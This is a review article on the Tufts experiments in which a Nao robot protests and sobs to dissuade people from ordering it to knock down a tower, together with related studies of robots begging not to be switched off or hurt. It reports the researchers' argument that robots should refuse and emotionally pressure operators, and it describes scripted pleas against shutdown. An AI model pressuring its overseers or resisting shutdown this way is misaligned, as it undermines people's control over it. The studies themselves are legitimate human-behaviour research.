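# Robot protest and distress: the Tufts experiments on whether people relent when a robot objects

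## The question and the task built to test it

The Tufts robot protest experiments tested whether people stop ordering a robot to do something when the robot objects and appears to cry. Gordon Briggs, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues ran them between 2012 and 2015 at Tufts University in Massachusetts. Each participant told a robot to knock down three towers of aluminium cans, one of which a robot had just finished building in front of them. When ordered to knock that one down, the robot protested, first in words and then by sobbing. Across the series, about two in five of the people who faced a protesting robot left the tower standing. The main account is *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2014).

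Scheutz, who trained in philosophy, formal logic and computer science, directs the university's Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory. Briggs was a doctoral student in computer science there at the time. According to Tufts University's *Research* page, the laboratory works on robots that take instructions in ordinary language and can justify their actions by appealing to norms.

### After the robot recognises a wrongful order

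The experiments grew out of machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral judgement into artificial agents. In one influential proposal, Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech described an "ethical governor" for military robots. It would compare an order to use lethal force with a formal version of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and decide whether the robot should carry it out. In *Getting Robots to Say No*, an interview with Mirsky (2016), Briggs explained that the name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast.

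A governor of this kind controls what the robot itself will do. In 2012 Briggs and Scheutz, in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, argued that this is only part of the problem. For its dealings with people to end well, they wrote, a robot has to perceive the situation correctly, judge whether an action is acceptable in that situation, and steer the interaction so that the person behaves ethically too. Most work in machine ethics had gone into judging the action, and they knew of none on steering the person.

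A robot that correctly detects that its operator has ordered something wrong can refuse or shut down, but the operator may still pursue the same goal by other means. Future robots may also have an override, a possibility that Briggs and Scheutz took from Arkin's work, which would let the operator cancel the refusal. Briggs and Scheutz therefore proposed that the robot should argue, and perhaps show distress, to make the operator reconsider first, because a confrontation that resembles one between people might be more persuasive than a simple refusal.

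People who give robots bad orders don't always mean harm. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, a later Scientific American article by the two researchers, gives some everyday examples. A distracted owner tells a household robot to pour the olive oil, not realising it is still in the kitchen next to a hot stove. A prankster orders a care robot to go and buy a pizza while the elderly woman it looks after is asleep on a park bench. The owner would presumably withdraw the order on learning where the robot is, but the prankster already knows the facts and would have to be talked out of it. The Tufts experiments are closer to the prankster's case, since the participants knew which tower they were asking the robot to destroy and who had built it.

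Earlier studies gave some reason to think that a robot's words could move people. Takayama, Groom and Nass had shown in 2009 that a robot could affect people's choices in a decision-making task by contradicting them. In *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 90 children watch an experimenter put a humanoid robot into a closet while it pleaded to stay out. Afterwards, 54% of the children said that this was not all right. But the children were only watching, and it was still unclear whether a person giving a robot orders would drop a goal because the robot objected.

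### What it means to believe a robot

A robot's protest might fail simply because nobody believes it. Rose, Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2008), in *Empirical Investigations into the Believability of Robot Affect*, argued that believability depends on the person and is not a property of the robot, and that the term covers several attitudes that can occur separately. Their running example was a robot that cries for help. The Tufts experiments used a later version of their scheme, in which Briggs and Scheutz labelled four senses of believability Bel1 to Bel4.

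- **Acting as if (Bel1).** The person responds to the robot as if it were a more sophisticated kind of agent, without necessarily thinking that it is one. Someone who hears the cry and calls back "What's wrong?" has done this.
- **Feeling (Bel2).** The robot arouses the inner response that a living being would arouse in the same circumstances. The cry gives the listener a jolt, even if the listener is sure that robots have no emotions.
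- **Recognising (Bel3).** The person can tell what the robot is displaying. An engineer who has spent weeks programming the cry knows that it expresses distress, and may feel nothing on hearing it except relief that it works.
- **Ascribing (Bel4).** The person credits the robot with the mental state on display, and thinks that it really is afraid.

The 2008 scheme differed in starting with mere receptivity, in which the person accepts that this object, unlike a coffee mug, could produce an emotional display.

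For a protesting robot, the distinction that matters most is between feeling upset by the protest and believing that the robot is upset. The sobbing may upset an operator for a moment, but the operator may then reflect that the robot has no feelings to hurt and repeat the order. Briggs and Scheutz said openly that they wanted people to behave well, and that it did not matter to them in itself whether people felt upset or believed the robot was sad. But people might behave well only if they feel upset, or only if they believe the robot is sad, which an experiment could test.

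Acting as if the robot were a person may need neither. Here Briggs and Scheutz relied on the computers-as-social-actors hypothesis, which holds that people apply social rules to machines while knowing that they are machines. Nass and Moon's *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) reviewed a series of experiments supporting the hypothesis and called the behaviour mindless. In one classic experiment, recounted in *Mobile Health Interventions*, people took a tutoring session on a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a computer in another room or a paper questionnaire. They seemed to be sparing the computer's feelings, but they denied this in interviews afterwards. One conjecture is that the habit evolved because treating any unknown thing that showed signs of agency as human was useful to a species that depends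 on social life.

Later work has weakened the hypothesis somewhat. A direct repeat of the original experiment with desktop computers found no effect. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) points out that the original participants used computers daily but had never met one that showed any social behaviour, so the situation was highly novel to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) reports the failed repeat but still expects the effect to hold for chatbots because they are new. A robot that talked about its pride in a tower was surely new to most students in 2012, so the hypothesis could well have held for them. It could hold less well for people who have lived with talking robots for years.

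People may also see agency or moral patiency in a robot. Agency is the capacity to decide and act for oneself, and moral patiency is the status of something that can be wronged or harmed. One can exist without the other. A newborn, for example, can hardly decide anything but can be wronged. Seeing either in a robot could make its protest persuasive. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues reasoned that a display may not dissuade someone who thinks no real distress or no real reasoning lies behind it. They added that how the person understands the social situation may also matter. An operator might believe the robot has a mind of its own and still think it should do as it is told.

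### The tower task

The robot was a Nao, a humanoid 23 inches (58 cm) tall that weighs 9.5 pounds (4.3 kg). The three towers were blue, yellow and red, and the robot would defend the red one.

Participants, who were Tufts students, first read a briefing that said they would command a robot in spoken English to knock over towers of cans. Toppling one tower was enough to complete the task, but the briefing said that knocking over more cans was better because it would test the robot more fully. Participants could therefore spare the red tower and still follow their instructions, and they had only a weak motive to topple it. The task measures the effect of a protest against that weak motive. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledged this limit, and doubted that many people would leave the red tower standing if they stood to earn a sizable sum for toppling all three.

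The briefing also listed the only four commands the robot would understand: find the tower of a given colour, knock it down, "Stop", and "We're done", which ended the session. The robot had to be facing a tower to knock it down. Otherwise it answered that it did not know what the person was referring to, so toppling the red tower took at least two deliberate orders. The list also gave participants no official way to reason with the robot or ask it what was the matter.

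After a first questionnaire the experimenter took the participant to the room and left again, on the pretext of activating a microphone headset. The Nao was standing at the red tower with one can still to place. It glanced at the participant, said hello and asked them to watch. Then it put the last can in place, raised its arms and cheered. It introduced itself as Noah, pointed at the tower and asked, "Do you see the tower I built myself?" It said that the tower had taken a long time to build and that it was very proud of it. The experimenter came back with the headset and carried the Nao to the centre of the room. On the way, the robot asked the participant to be careful around its tower.

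This scene gives the later protest a reason anybody can understand: the robot made the thing and does not want to destroy it. Without the scene, a participant might put the protest down to a fault. Nobody owns the cans in any serious sense and no human being suffers if they fall, so the only possible victim is the robot. That makes the task quite different from the unlawful military order that helped inspire the research. Briggs and Scheutz described the harm as psychological "harm" to a robot, and the quotation marks are theirs.

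The experimenter then left the room again, this time to control the robot. In this setup, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person operates a machine that seems to act by itself. Kahn and colleagues used it in their closet study because it lets a robot show behaviour that is beyond its present abilities but that a future robot could manage, and because it gives every participant practically the same encounter. However, some participants may suspect that a person is controlling the robot, and they would then have good reason to regard the sobbing as a trick. The questionnaire at the end therefore asked whether the robot had seemed remote-controlled or autonomous.

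With the blue and yellow towers the robot simply obeyed. It acknowledged the order, walked straight into the tower and said "okay". In the control condition, the comparison group, it treated the red tower in the same way. For everyone else, an order to knock down the red tower set off a script that escalated each time the person repeated the order:

1. At the first order the robot said, "Look, I just built the red tower!"
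2. At the second it said, "But I worked really hard on it!"
3. At the third it cried, "Please, no!", knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made a sobbing noise.
4. At the fourth it walked slowly to the tower with its head down and knocked it over. It knelt and sobbed again just before the tower fell or just after.

The robot protested verbally before it knelt and sobbed, so a participant who gave up after the first or second order heard a protest but never saw the distress display. If the tower survived in that case, the sobbing cannot be the reason. When a participant stopped the robot and sent it to another tower after the script had passed its second step, the script went back to that step. Anyone who later returned to the red tower therefore faced at least one more objection before the robot would topple it. In later experiments, a second robot protested on the builder's behalf, using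 the same lines in the third person.

The robot resists three orders but obeys the fourth, so the decision stays with the human throughout, much as it would with an operator who has an override. The task therefore tests whether a robot can dissuade people, and is a poor guide to what they do when a robot keeps refusing. Participants did not know that the robot would eventually obey, however. Briggs told Mirsky that some people may have stopped because three protests convinced them that the robot was unable to do what they asked. Their behavior would look the same as that of people who stopped out of pity.

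Briggs and Scheutz recorded whether the red tower was still standing at the end, the sequence of orders, and how far each person had gone in the script. Because there were two other towers, they could also see whether someone turned the robot away from the red tower and came back to it later. In the final questionnaire, participants rated things such as how comfortable they had felt giving the order and how cooperative the robot had been, on scales from 1 to 9.

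The researchers predicted that people whose robot protested would be more hesitant to order it to topple the red tower than people in the control condition, and less comfortable doing so. They also predicted that, among people whose robot protested, those who felt more uncomfortable would hesitate more, as would those who saw more agency in the robot.

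## Experiments comparing robots that object with robots that do not

### The first tower experiment

The results of the first experiment matched both predictions about the two groups, though the sample was very small. Briggs and Scheutz divided 20 Tufts students into two groups of ten, each with six men and four women. In the control condition, all ten toppled the red tower. Of the ten whose robot protested, six toppled it and four refrained.

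Most of the people who toppled the red tower did not do so immediately. After the robot objected, eight of the ten people sent it to a different tower. The other two had left the red tower for last, so they had nowhere else to send the robot. Only four red towers were still standing at the end, so at least four of the eight must have toppled theirs later.

Briggs and Scheutz thought people switched towers because they were acting as if the robot were a person. On this reading, the protest surprised people, and they backed off as they might have with another human. A more mundane explanation is that when the robot didn't carry out the order, people may simply have tried one of the other two towers.

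Some participants in the series also tried to bargain with the robot, although the briefing had listed only four commands. One told it to knock the tower down and then rebuild it, and another offered to help rebuild it. They may have thought the robot would understand, or they may just have been testing what it could do.

Four questionnaire ratings differed significantly between the groups:

| Rating, on a scale from 1 to 9 | Robot protested | Robot obeyed | p |
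|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in ordering the robot to knock down the red tower | 5.0 | 8.5 | .0001 |
| The robot's level of comprehension | 7.9 | 4.1 | .0036 |
| The robot appeared to disobey | 6.2 | 2.4 | .0132 |
| The robot was cooperative | 6.1 | 8.7 | below .0001 |

The ratings for disobedience and cooperation mostly confirm that people noticed the protest, while the comfort rating is better evidence of its effect on them. People in the control condition reported almost no discomfort, and those who met a protest averaged exactly the midpoint of the scale. Briggs and Scheutz printed some participants' comments in 2012. One wrote that the crying "really did make me uncomfortable", and another admitted to being "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation" than expected.

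More surprisingly, people thought the robot understood far more when it objected, even though both groups used the same four commands with the same robot. Perhaps a robot that gives a reason for not wanting to follow an order seems to know what the order means.

### How much twenty people can show

Briggs and Scheutz compared the number of toppled towers with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Suppose that the protest made no difference, and that four of the twenty people would have spared the tower whichever group they were in. The test gives the probability that chance alone would put all four in the protest group. There are 4,845 ways to pick four people out of twenty, and 210 ways to pick all four from the ten who met a protest. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k people out of n:

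C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845 ≈ .043

If protests had no effect, a split this lopsided would turn up about once in 23 such experiments, just under the usual threshold of .05. The 2012 paper gives the p-value as .4334, which would be no real evidence of an effect. The 2014 paper gives .0433, which matches the calculation, so the earlier figure is evidently missing a zero.

The result is still fragile. Briggs and Scheutz expected that a protest, if it had any effect, would make people more hesitant, so they used a one-sided test, which counts only splits in that direction. A two-sided test also counts the opposite split, with all four who refrained in the control condition, and gives a p-value of about .087. If one of those four had toppled the tower, even the one-sided p-value would have been 120 / 1,140, or about .105.

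Both papers also report a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.93. This is presumably the interval for the odds ratio, where 1 means no difference between the groups. If so, the data are consistent with anything from an enormous effect to a barely noticeable one.

Briggs and Scheutz also tested many questionnaire items separately and reported no correction for doing so. With a threshold of .05, about one test in twenty will look significant even if there are no real effects. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The comfort result would remain significant even with several hundred items, the comprehension result with up to 13, and the disobedience result with only up to three. The evidence that the protest made people less comfortable is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for how many people it stopped is much weaker.

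The two groups also differed in how much work it took to get the tower toppled. People whose robot spoke and sobbed in protest had to give the order four times instead of once, and some may have given up because they lost patience. A third group, whose robot silently failed to respond to the first three orders, would have shown how much of the effect came from the protest.

### Switching off a robot that asks to stay on

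An off button avoids this problem because the robot can object but cannot get in the way. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany gave 85 people, nearly all of them students, the chance to switch off a Nao.

Each participant first spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a week of activities and then answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot. With some participants it was sociable, joking and talking about its likes and its upcoming birthday, while with the rest it was polite but kept strictly to the task.

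A voice over the loudspeakers then said that saving the data might take some time and that "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half the people in each group, the robot cried out "No!", begged them not to switch it off and said it was scared of staying in the dark, while for the others it said nothing.

Of the 43 people who heard the robot object, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not object. Fisher's test gives a two-sided p of about .0007. If one more person in the objection group had switched the robot off, p would have risen only to about .0016, so the result doesn't depend on a single participant. Whether the robot had been sociable did not significantly affect people's choice.

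Horstmann and colleagues also timed how long people waited after the robot finished speaking before they first tried to switch it off. People who went ahead waited an average of 10.0 seconds after an objection and 4.7 seconds without one. Most of the extra time came from people whose robot had been businesslike until then, who waited 14.4 seconds after an objection and 4.3 seconds without one. After a sociable conversation, the averages were 6.2 and 5.1 seconds.

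The researchers had predicted the opposite, that an objection would have the most effect after a sociable conversation. They suggested afterwards that people needed time to make sense of an emotional outburst from a machine that had shown no feelings before. If so, a long pause may reflect puzzlement more than sympathy. The objection did little to slow people with strongly negative attitudes towards robots.

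The reasons people gave for leaving the robot on suggest sympathy. Of the 14 who did so, some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for the robot because it was afraid, and six did not want to act against its will. Three wrote that they had been free to choose, two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection. At Tufts, a person might have stopped because the robot seemed unable to comply, but here the robot had no part in carrying out the decision.

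However, these people had even less reason to override the robot than the students at Tufts did, because nothing depended on switching it off. On average, they rated the loudspeaker announcement about halfway between a request and a free choice. Even so, 30 of the 43 people who heard the robot beg switched it off.

### Shaking a robot that cries

Marieke Wieringa's doctoral research at Radboud University in the Netherlands went further, because in one experiment sparing the robot had a downside for participants. The university's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes several tests from her thesis, which she defended in 2024. In some tests, participants watched videos of people treating robots well or badly, and in others they had to shake a robot violently themselves. Sometimes the robot did not react, and sometimes it made pitiful sounds and showed other signs that people associate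 with pain. Participants were less willing to shake the robot again if it had seemed to suffer.

In one experiment, participants could choose between shaking the robot and doing a boring task, and the longer they shook the robot, the less time they had to spend on the task. Wieringa reported that most people had no problem shaking a silent robot, but chose the boring task once the robot began to make pitiful sounds. The university's summary gives no counts, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

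The crying may not have persuaded people that the robot could feel pain. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replicated an earlier finding that people credited a robot with a greater capacity for pain after somebody had harmed it, but found no evidence that it mattered whether the robot could detect and simulate emotions. Crying might therefore change what people do to a robot without changing what they believe about it, a gap between feeling and ascribing that the Tufts researchers had described.

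### Robots that begged in vain

*Robot Abuse* (Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier experiment at Eindhoven University of Technology, also in the Netherlands, based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram told participants to teach word pairs to a learner and to punish each mistake with a stronger electric shock. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in growing pain. In the Eindhoven version, the learner was a robot that had a movable face and arms and begged for mercy. All 20 participants went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the Milgram experiment that the study copied.

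The robot said that the shocks were becoming too much and were hurting it, begged "Please, please stop", warned that its circuits could not handle the voltage, and refused to go on with the experiment. These protests were at least as explicit as those of the Nao at Tufts. The robot's movements also grew more intense as the voltage rose.

But the instructions gave participants much less freedom to stop. The experimenter told them in advance that they must give the shocks even if the robot refused to continue. He stayed in the room and, if they wanted to stop, urged them up to three times to go on. According to Bartneck and colleagues, participants showed compassion for the robot, but the urging always got them to continue. The cover story also gave the shocks a purpose, since the robot supposedly had a new learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity.

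Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people are less concerned about abusing robots than about abusing humans. They took this as a limit of the "media equation", the broader claim behind the computers-as-social-actors hypothesis that people treat media much as they treat other people. The comparison with Milgram partly supports them, because his experimenter was also insistent and most of his participants still stopped before the end. But Milgram tested different people, decades earlier. In *Exploring the abuse of robots* (2008), Bartneck and Hu later added that participants might have gone beyond 450 volts if the scale had allowed it.

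The experiment also had no group with a silent robot. Because all 20 participants reached the maximum, it cannot show whether the pleas made people more reluctant along the way. The result also does not prove that nobody would stop. If 14% of people would heed such a robot, a sample of 20 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

Another experiment from Eindhoven did not include the urging. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with an expressive face. Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, which would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot immediately began to beg. Its speech slowed down as participants turned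 the dial to switch it off, and sped up again if they turned the dial back.

The experimenter did not press anyone to go on, and participants could have left the robot on. All of them switched it off, and the researchers analysed data from 38 of them. These 38 took 34.5 seconds on average if the robot had been clever and agreeable in the game, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Bartneck and colleagues thought the cleverer robot seemed more alive, but conceded that it may only have seemed more expensive. Because the robot begged in every group, the experiment cannot show how much the begging slowed people down.

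### What payment and pressure might change

The results line up roughly with how firmly somebody had told the participants to go ahead:

| Experiment | What participants had to do | Gave way when the robot objected | Gave way when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horstmann and colleagues | Switch the robot off if they liked | 13 of 43 | 1 of 42 |
| Briggs and Scheutz | Topple at least one tower, preferably more | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
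| Bartneck and colleagues, switching off | Switch the robot off, as announced beforehand | 0 of 38 | No such group |
| Bartneck and colleagues, electric shocks | Continue even if the robot refused, with the experimenter urging them on | 0 of 20 | No such group |

Between 30% and 40% of people gave way to the robot when the instructions left the choice open, and nobody did when the instructions told them what to do. An order from a human may outweigh a plea from a robot, but the experiments also differed in many other ways. The robots looked different and begged for different things, and the electric shock experiment and the German study were more than a decade apart. In the switching-off study at Eindhoven, a plain instruction was enough to make people comply, which suggests that an experimenter need not stand over them and insist.

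None of these experiments tested the effect of money. The Eindhoven participants received five euros just for taking part, so the payment cannot explain why they all continued to the end. Briggs and Scheutz doubted that the effect of the robot's protest would survive a large payment. They also suggested a cheaper test, in which participants would have to topple all three towers to succeed. But they thought that people might be more reluctant to upset a robot they knew they would have to work with again.

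For the same reason, they cautioned that it would be "a bit overly optimistic" to claim that protests could ensure ethical outcomes on a battlefield because protests had some success in an experiment with a Nao robot and soda cans. Soldiers have orders and may believe that lives depend on carrying them out, while the students at Tufts had little reason to insist.

Wieringa's boring task is the only case here where people gave up some of their own time to spare a robot, so the effect can apparently persist when it requires a small sacrifice. To find out how large that sacrifice can be, researchers would have to vary the payment or the pressure while keeping the protest the same, and at each level include a robot that does not protest.

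## How the robot, its voice and the person affect the outcome

After the first experiment, the Tufts researchers kept the task and its weak motive but had every robot protest, to study what might make a protest more or less persuasive. They varied whose tower the robot defended, whether it looked like a person and whether it spoke aloud.

### Whose tower the robot defends

Experiment 2 repeated the protest condition of the first experiment with 13 new students. Five had the robot topple the red tower and eight refrained. One of the eight never ordered the robot to knock it down, so the robot never protested. The robot's display of pride in its tower may have deterred this person, or they may have thought that knocking down two towers was enough.

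Briggs and Scheutz write in their 2014 discussion that six people toppled the tower, but their results support five. Those who refrained rated the robot's autonomy at 6.13 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9. That average is possible with eight whole-number ratings (49 divided by 8) but not with seven, the number who would have refrained if six had toppled the tower.

In Experiment 3, one robot built the tower and another protested. A Nao called Nao-7 finished the red tower while a second Nao stood beside it and celebrated. The experimenter then took Nao-7 out of the room, and the participant gave orders to the second robot. It objected on Nao-7's behalf, with lines such as "But Nao-7 worked really hard on it!" Seven of the 14 participants refrained.

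Briggs and Scheutz compared two predictions. If people mainly want to protect the robot that built the tower, they should hesitate more when that robot protests. If they mainly want to avoid upsetting the robot in front of them, it should not matter who built the tower. The results of the two experiments did not differ significantly, and Briggs and Scheutz concluded that the protest influences people more than the identity of the robot being wronged. But the robot that built the tower could lose it in both experiments, so someone who cared only about that robot had a reason to refrain in both.

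The second robot did change how people saw the robot they were commanding. They rated it as more autonomous than the lone robot in Experiment 2 (7.2 against 4.9), but thought it understood less (5.9 against 8.3). Briggs and Scheutz suggested that a robot that speaks up for another seems more socially sophisticated, or that people find it hard to believe one hidden operator is running two robots. They had no good explanation for the lower understanding rating.

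### A robot on wheels

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (2014), Briggs and colleagues kept the scene with two robots but varied the body of the one that took orders. It was a Nao for 13 students and an iRobot Create for the other 14. The Create is a wheeled relative of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and the researchers had built it up to about the Nao's size. A Nao built the red tower in both cases.

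Four of the 13 people with the Nao spared the tower for good, as did three of the 14 with the Create. Including them, eight people turned the Nao away from the tower at some point and five turned the Create away. Neither difference was significant (one-sided p = .45 and .17), and people did not credit the Nao with significantly more agency than the Create.

The researchers found this encouraging, because robots for hospitals or armies will probably have whatever shape suits the job. In *Overselling*, a 2015 position paper, Briggs took the result as support for the view that behaviour can matter more than looks when people judge what a robot is. He conceded that nobody had yet established which feature of the robot's language was responsible.

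The Create also could not kneel or lower its head into its hand. If the Nao had clearly done better, the cause could have been either its human shape or its fuller display of distress.

### A protest on a screen

All these robots spoke, and one theory holds that a voice is enough to make people treat a machine as they would a person. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz tested this in *When Robots Object* (2015), with 42 students and a Nao that objected to knocking down its own tower. Half of the students heard the robot speak, and the other half read its words on a laptop that beeped when a message appeared. In the written version, a crying emoticon replaced the sobbing noise, but the robot still knelt and lowered its head.

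Eight of the 21 people who heard the protest refrained, compared with 11 of the 21 who read it (two-sided p = .54). The paper nevertheless concludes that speech probably causes slightly more hesitation than writing.

The mistake seems to come from how the researchers read a Bayesian analysis of the difference between the groups, speech minus text. The most likely values were below zero. The paper describes the quantity as the share of people who toppled the tower, so a negative value would mean that fewer people did so after a spoken protest. But 62% toppled it after a spoken protest and 48% after a written one, so the difference is positive. The difference would be negative if the analysis used the share who refrained, 38% minus 52%. In that case the analysis agrees with the counts, and the paper's conclusion is backwards.

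### Seven groups and one control

Here are all the groups whose robot protested, including the one from Experiment 1:

| Study | Robot giving the protest | Whose tower | Form of protest | Refrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Nao | Its own | Spoken | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Experiment 2 | Nao | Its own | Spoken | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Experiment 3 | Nao | Another robot's | Spoken | 7 of 14 (50%) |
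| Appearance study, 2014 | Nao | Another robot's | Spoken | 4 of 13 (31%) |
| Appearance study, 2014 | Create | Another robot's | Spoken | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Speech and text study, 2015 | Nao | Its own | Spoken | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| Speech and text study, 2015 | Nao | Its own | Written | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| All groups | | | | 45 of 106 (42%) |

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later wrote in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* that, across the series, roughly one-third to one-half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of objections. They said the effect appeared regardless of the robot's identity, shape or means of communication. That range fits the overall total, but the rates in separate groups run from 21% to 62%.

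The claim that the effect appeared every time is harder to defend, because the researchers ran the control condition only once, with ten people. They never tested an obedient Create, or an obedient Nao that wrote on a laptop. All ten people in the control condition toppled the red tower, but even if a quarter of people would spare it without any protest, everyone in a group of ten would still topple it about one time in 18. The person in Experiment 2 who never gave the order shows that some people do spare it without a protest. The Create's result, in which three of 14 people spared the tower, is therefore weak evidence that its protest had any effect.

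The later studies strengthen the evidence that protest in general has an effect. Comparing all 106 people with the ten in the control condition gives a one-sided p-value of about .006, compared with .043 in Experiment 1 alone. This comparison is less rigorous than a proper experiment because the researchers did not randomly assign people across the studies.

The groups are also too small to show that the robot's body, its voice or the ownership of the tower makes no difference. For the Nao and the Create, the gap between the shares who refrained is 31% − 21%, or 9 points before rounding. A rough 95% interval comes from the standard error of that gap:

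√(0.31 × 0.69 / 13 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 14) ≈ 0.17

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −24 to +42 points, so the data are consistent with the Nao being far more persuasive than the Create or the Create being considerably more persuasive than the Nao. The researchers would have needed about 340 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 9 points.

The table also shows how much these percentages can vary by chance. The Nao group in the appearance study went through almost the same procedure as the people in Experiment 3, but 31% refrained in one and 50% in the other. If all 106 people had the same 42% chance of refraining, seven groups of these sizes would differ at least this much about one time in three.

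Pooling similar groups gives a somewhat better estimate of whether ownership matters. When a talking Nao defended its own tower, 20 of 44 people refrained (45%), and when it defended another robot's, 11 of 27 did (41%). The interval for that difference is still wide, from about −19 to +28 points. Pooling gives less support to the view that looks don't matter, since 21% of people refrained with the Create, compared with 41% with the Naos in the same role.

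### Human likeness outside the tower task

People who watch somebody mistreat a robot seem to care more if it looks human. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed each of 201 people one of three short videos. In the first, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the second, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot, and in the third, they hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid. Viewers' reported anger averaged 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Guilt followed a similar pattern, at 2.70, 3.46 and 3.15, although the difference between the humanoid and the spider was only marginal.

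The robots were also abused in different ways, so some of the anger may have been a response to the kicking and taunting, which many viewers saw as bullying. Even so, the result makes it risky to conclude from 27 students that appearance doesn't matter. Both findings can be right, because the viewers reported feelings and had no decision to make. The Create also pleaded in plain English, which may make up for much of what its body lacks.

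A robot's shape can change what people do as well as what they feel. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) sent a robotic service table to 44 students who had just finished an experiment, with a tablet inviting them to answer up to 300 more questions. Students answered an average of 132.9 questions when the table was 95 cm tall and 80.6 when it was 132 cm tall, a difference at the threshold of statistical significance (p = .05). The table asked for a favour and did not object to anything. Neither version looked human, so comparing humanoids with other robots may miss some features that matter, such as height.

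### Why some people relent

In Experiments 2 and 3, Briggs and Scheutz found no significant difference in discomfort between those who refrained and those who toppled the tower, so feeling worse about giving the order doesn't appear to explain why some people refrained. Women reported more discomfort than men (3.0 against 4.9 on the comfort scale, p = .057), but all the gender differences the researchers reported were in ratings, not in whether the tower fell.

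People do not always act on their feelings. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which appears to draw on the same 201 viewers as the 2025 study, quotes one person who wrote, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings". Somebody who thinks this way might feel uncomfortable and repeat the order anyway.

The timing of the questionnaire could also have hidden a link between discomfort and refusing to topple the tower. Participants rated their comfort after the task. By then, those who had toppled the tower had heard every objection and all the sobbing, while those who gave up after the first objection had heard only one mild sentence. If the two groups reported similar discomfort, those who gave up early may have been more sensitive to begin with.

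In Experiment 2, people who refrained rated the robot as more autonomous than those who toppled the tower did (6.13 against 3, p = .027), which fits the idea that a protest works better if the robot seems to have a mind. But other questions about agency in the same experiment showed no such difference, and neither did Experiment 3 or the appearance study. People in Experiment 3 saw the robot as more autonomous overall but did not refrain more often. The outcome in Experiment 2 could also have affected the ratings, since a robot that gives in at the fourth order may look more like a machine under somebody's control.

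People who toppled the red tower and people who refrained differed most clearly in whether they thought knocking it down was the robot's job. In the appearance study, Briggs and colleagues asked whether the robot had been "supposed to" knock it down, on a scale from 1 (no) to 9 (yes). Those who refrained averaged 3.9 and those who toppled it averaged 7.7 (p = .0008). This fits the earlier results from Experiments 2 and 3 combined, where people who toppled the tower found the robot more annoying (3.4 against 1.6) and less cooperative (5.7 against 7.7), as one might if a subordinate kept arguing about an assigned task.

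Again, the participants answered afterwards, so those who had spared the tower could easily decide that knocking it down had never been part of the job, while those who had insisted on it had a motive to think it was. Researchers could test whether the belief drives the decision by telling some people beforehand that the robot must topple all three towers and others that it may choose.

Participants also gave different answers when asked what it meant for the robot to be "supposed to" obey. About 13 of the 27 said that somebody had designed or programmed it to do so. Another six thought that the robot could choose but still ought to obey during the task. One of these six wrote that robots, "in spite of their personal feelings", should "default to my commands".

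Believing that the robot has agency can therefore lead people either to relent or to insist. In his interview with Mirsky, Briggs described people who credit the robot with a lot of agency and treat it as a subordinate who has to do the job whether it wants to or not. Others see it as a mere machine and conclude that someone programmed it to refuse. If some people who credit the robot with a lot of agency insist, and some who credit it with little give up, average agency ratings may hardly differ between those who topple the tower and those who refrain, even though agency matters a lot to each person's decision.

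Six of the seven people who refrained in the appearance study explained why. Five mentioned the robot's distress or their own unease, including one who "felt too guilty" to go on. The sixth, who had rated the robot low on agency, gave up, writing, "I doubted that it would ever knock down the red tower". The total of 45 people who refrained includes this person, whom the robot had not persuaded.

In Experiment 3, three people expressed regret when asked what they would do differently next time. One said they would probably spare the red tower because of the work that had gone into it. Two others, who had felt most strongly that the robot was following their gaze, wanted the towers to fall in a different order. One of them was curious what the robot's mood would be if the red tower fell first.

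One participant, whose robot was defending its own tower, responded in a third way, rebuilding the fallen yellow tower in front of the red one in the hope of tricking the robot into knocking down both at once. The protest had convinced this person that the robot would not do what they wanted, so they tried to get around its refusal.

### Reason and distress

The robot gave a reason with its first two objections and displayed distress with its third, so anyone who gave the order three times encountered both. No group faced a robot that would use only one of the two.

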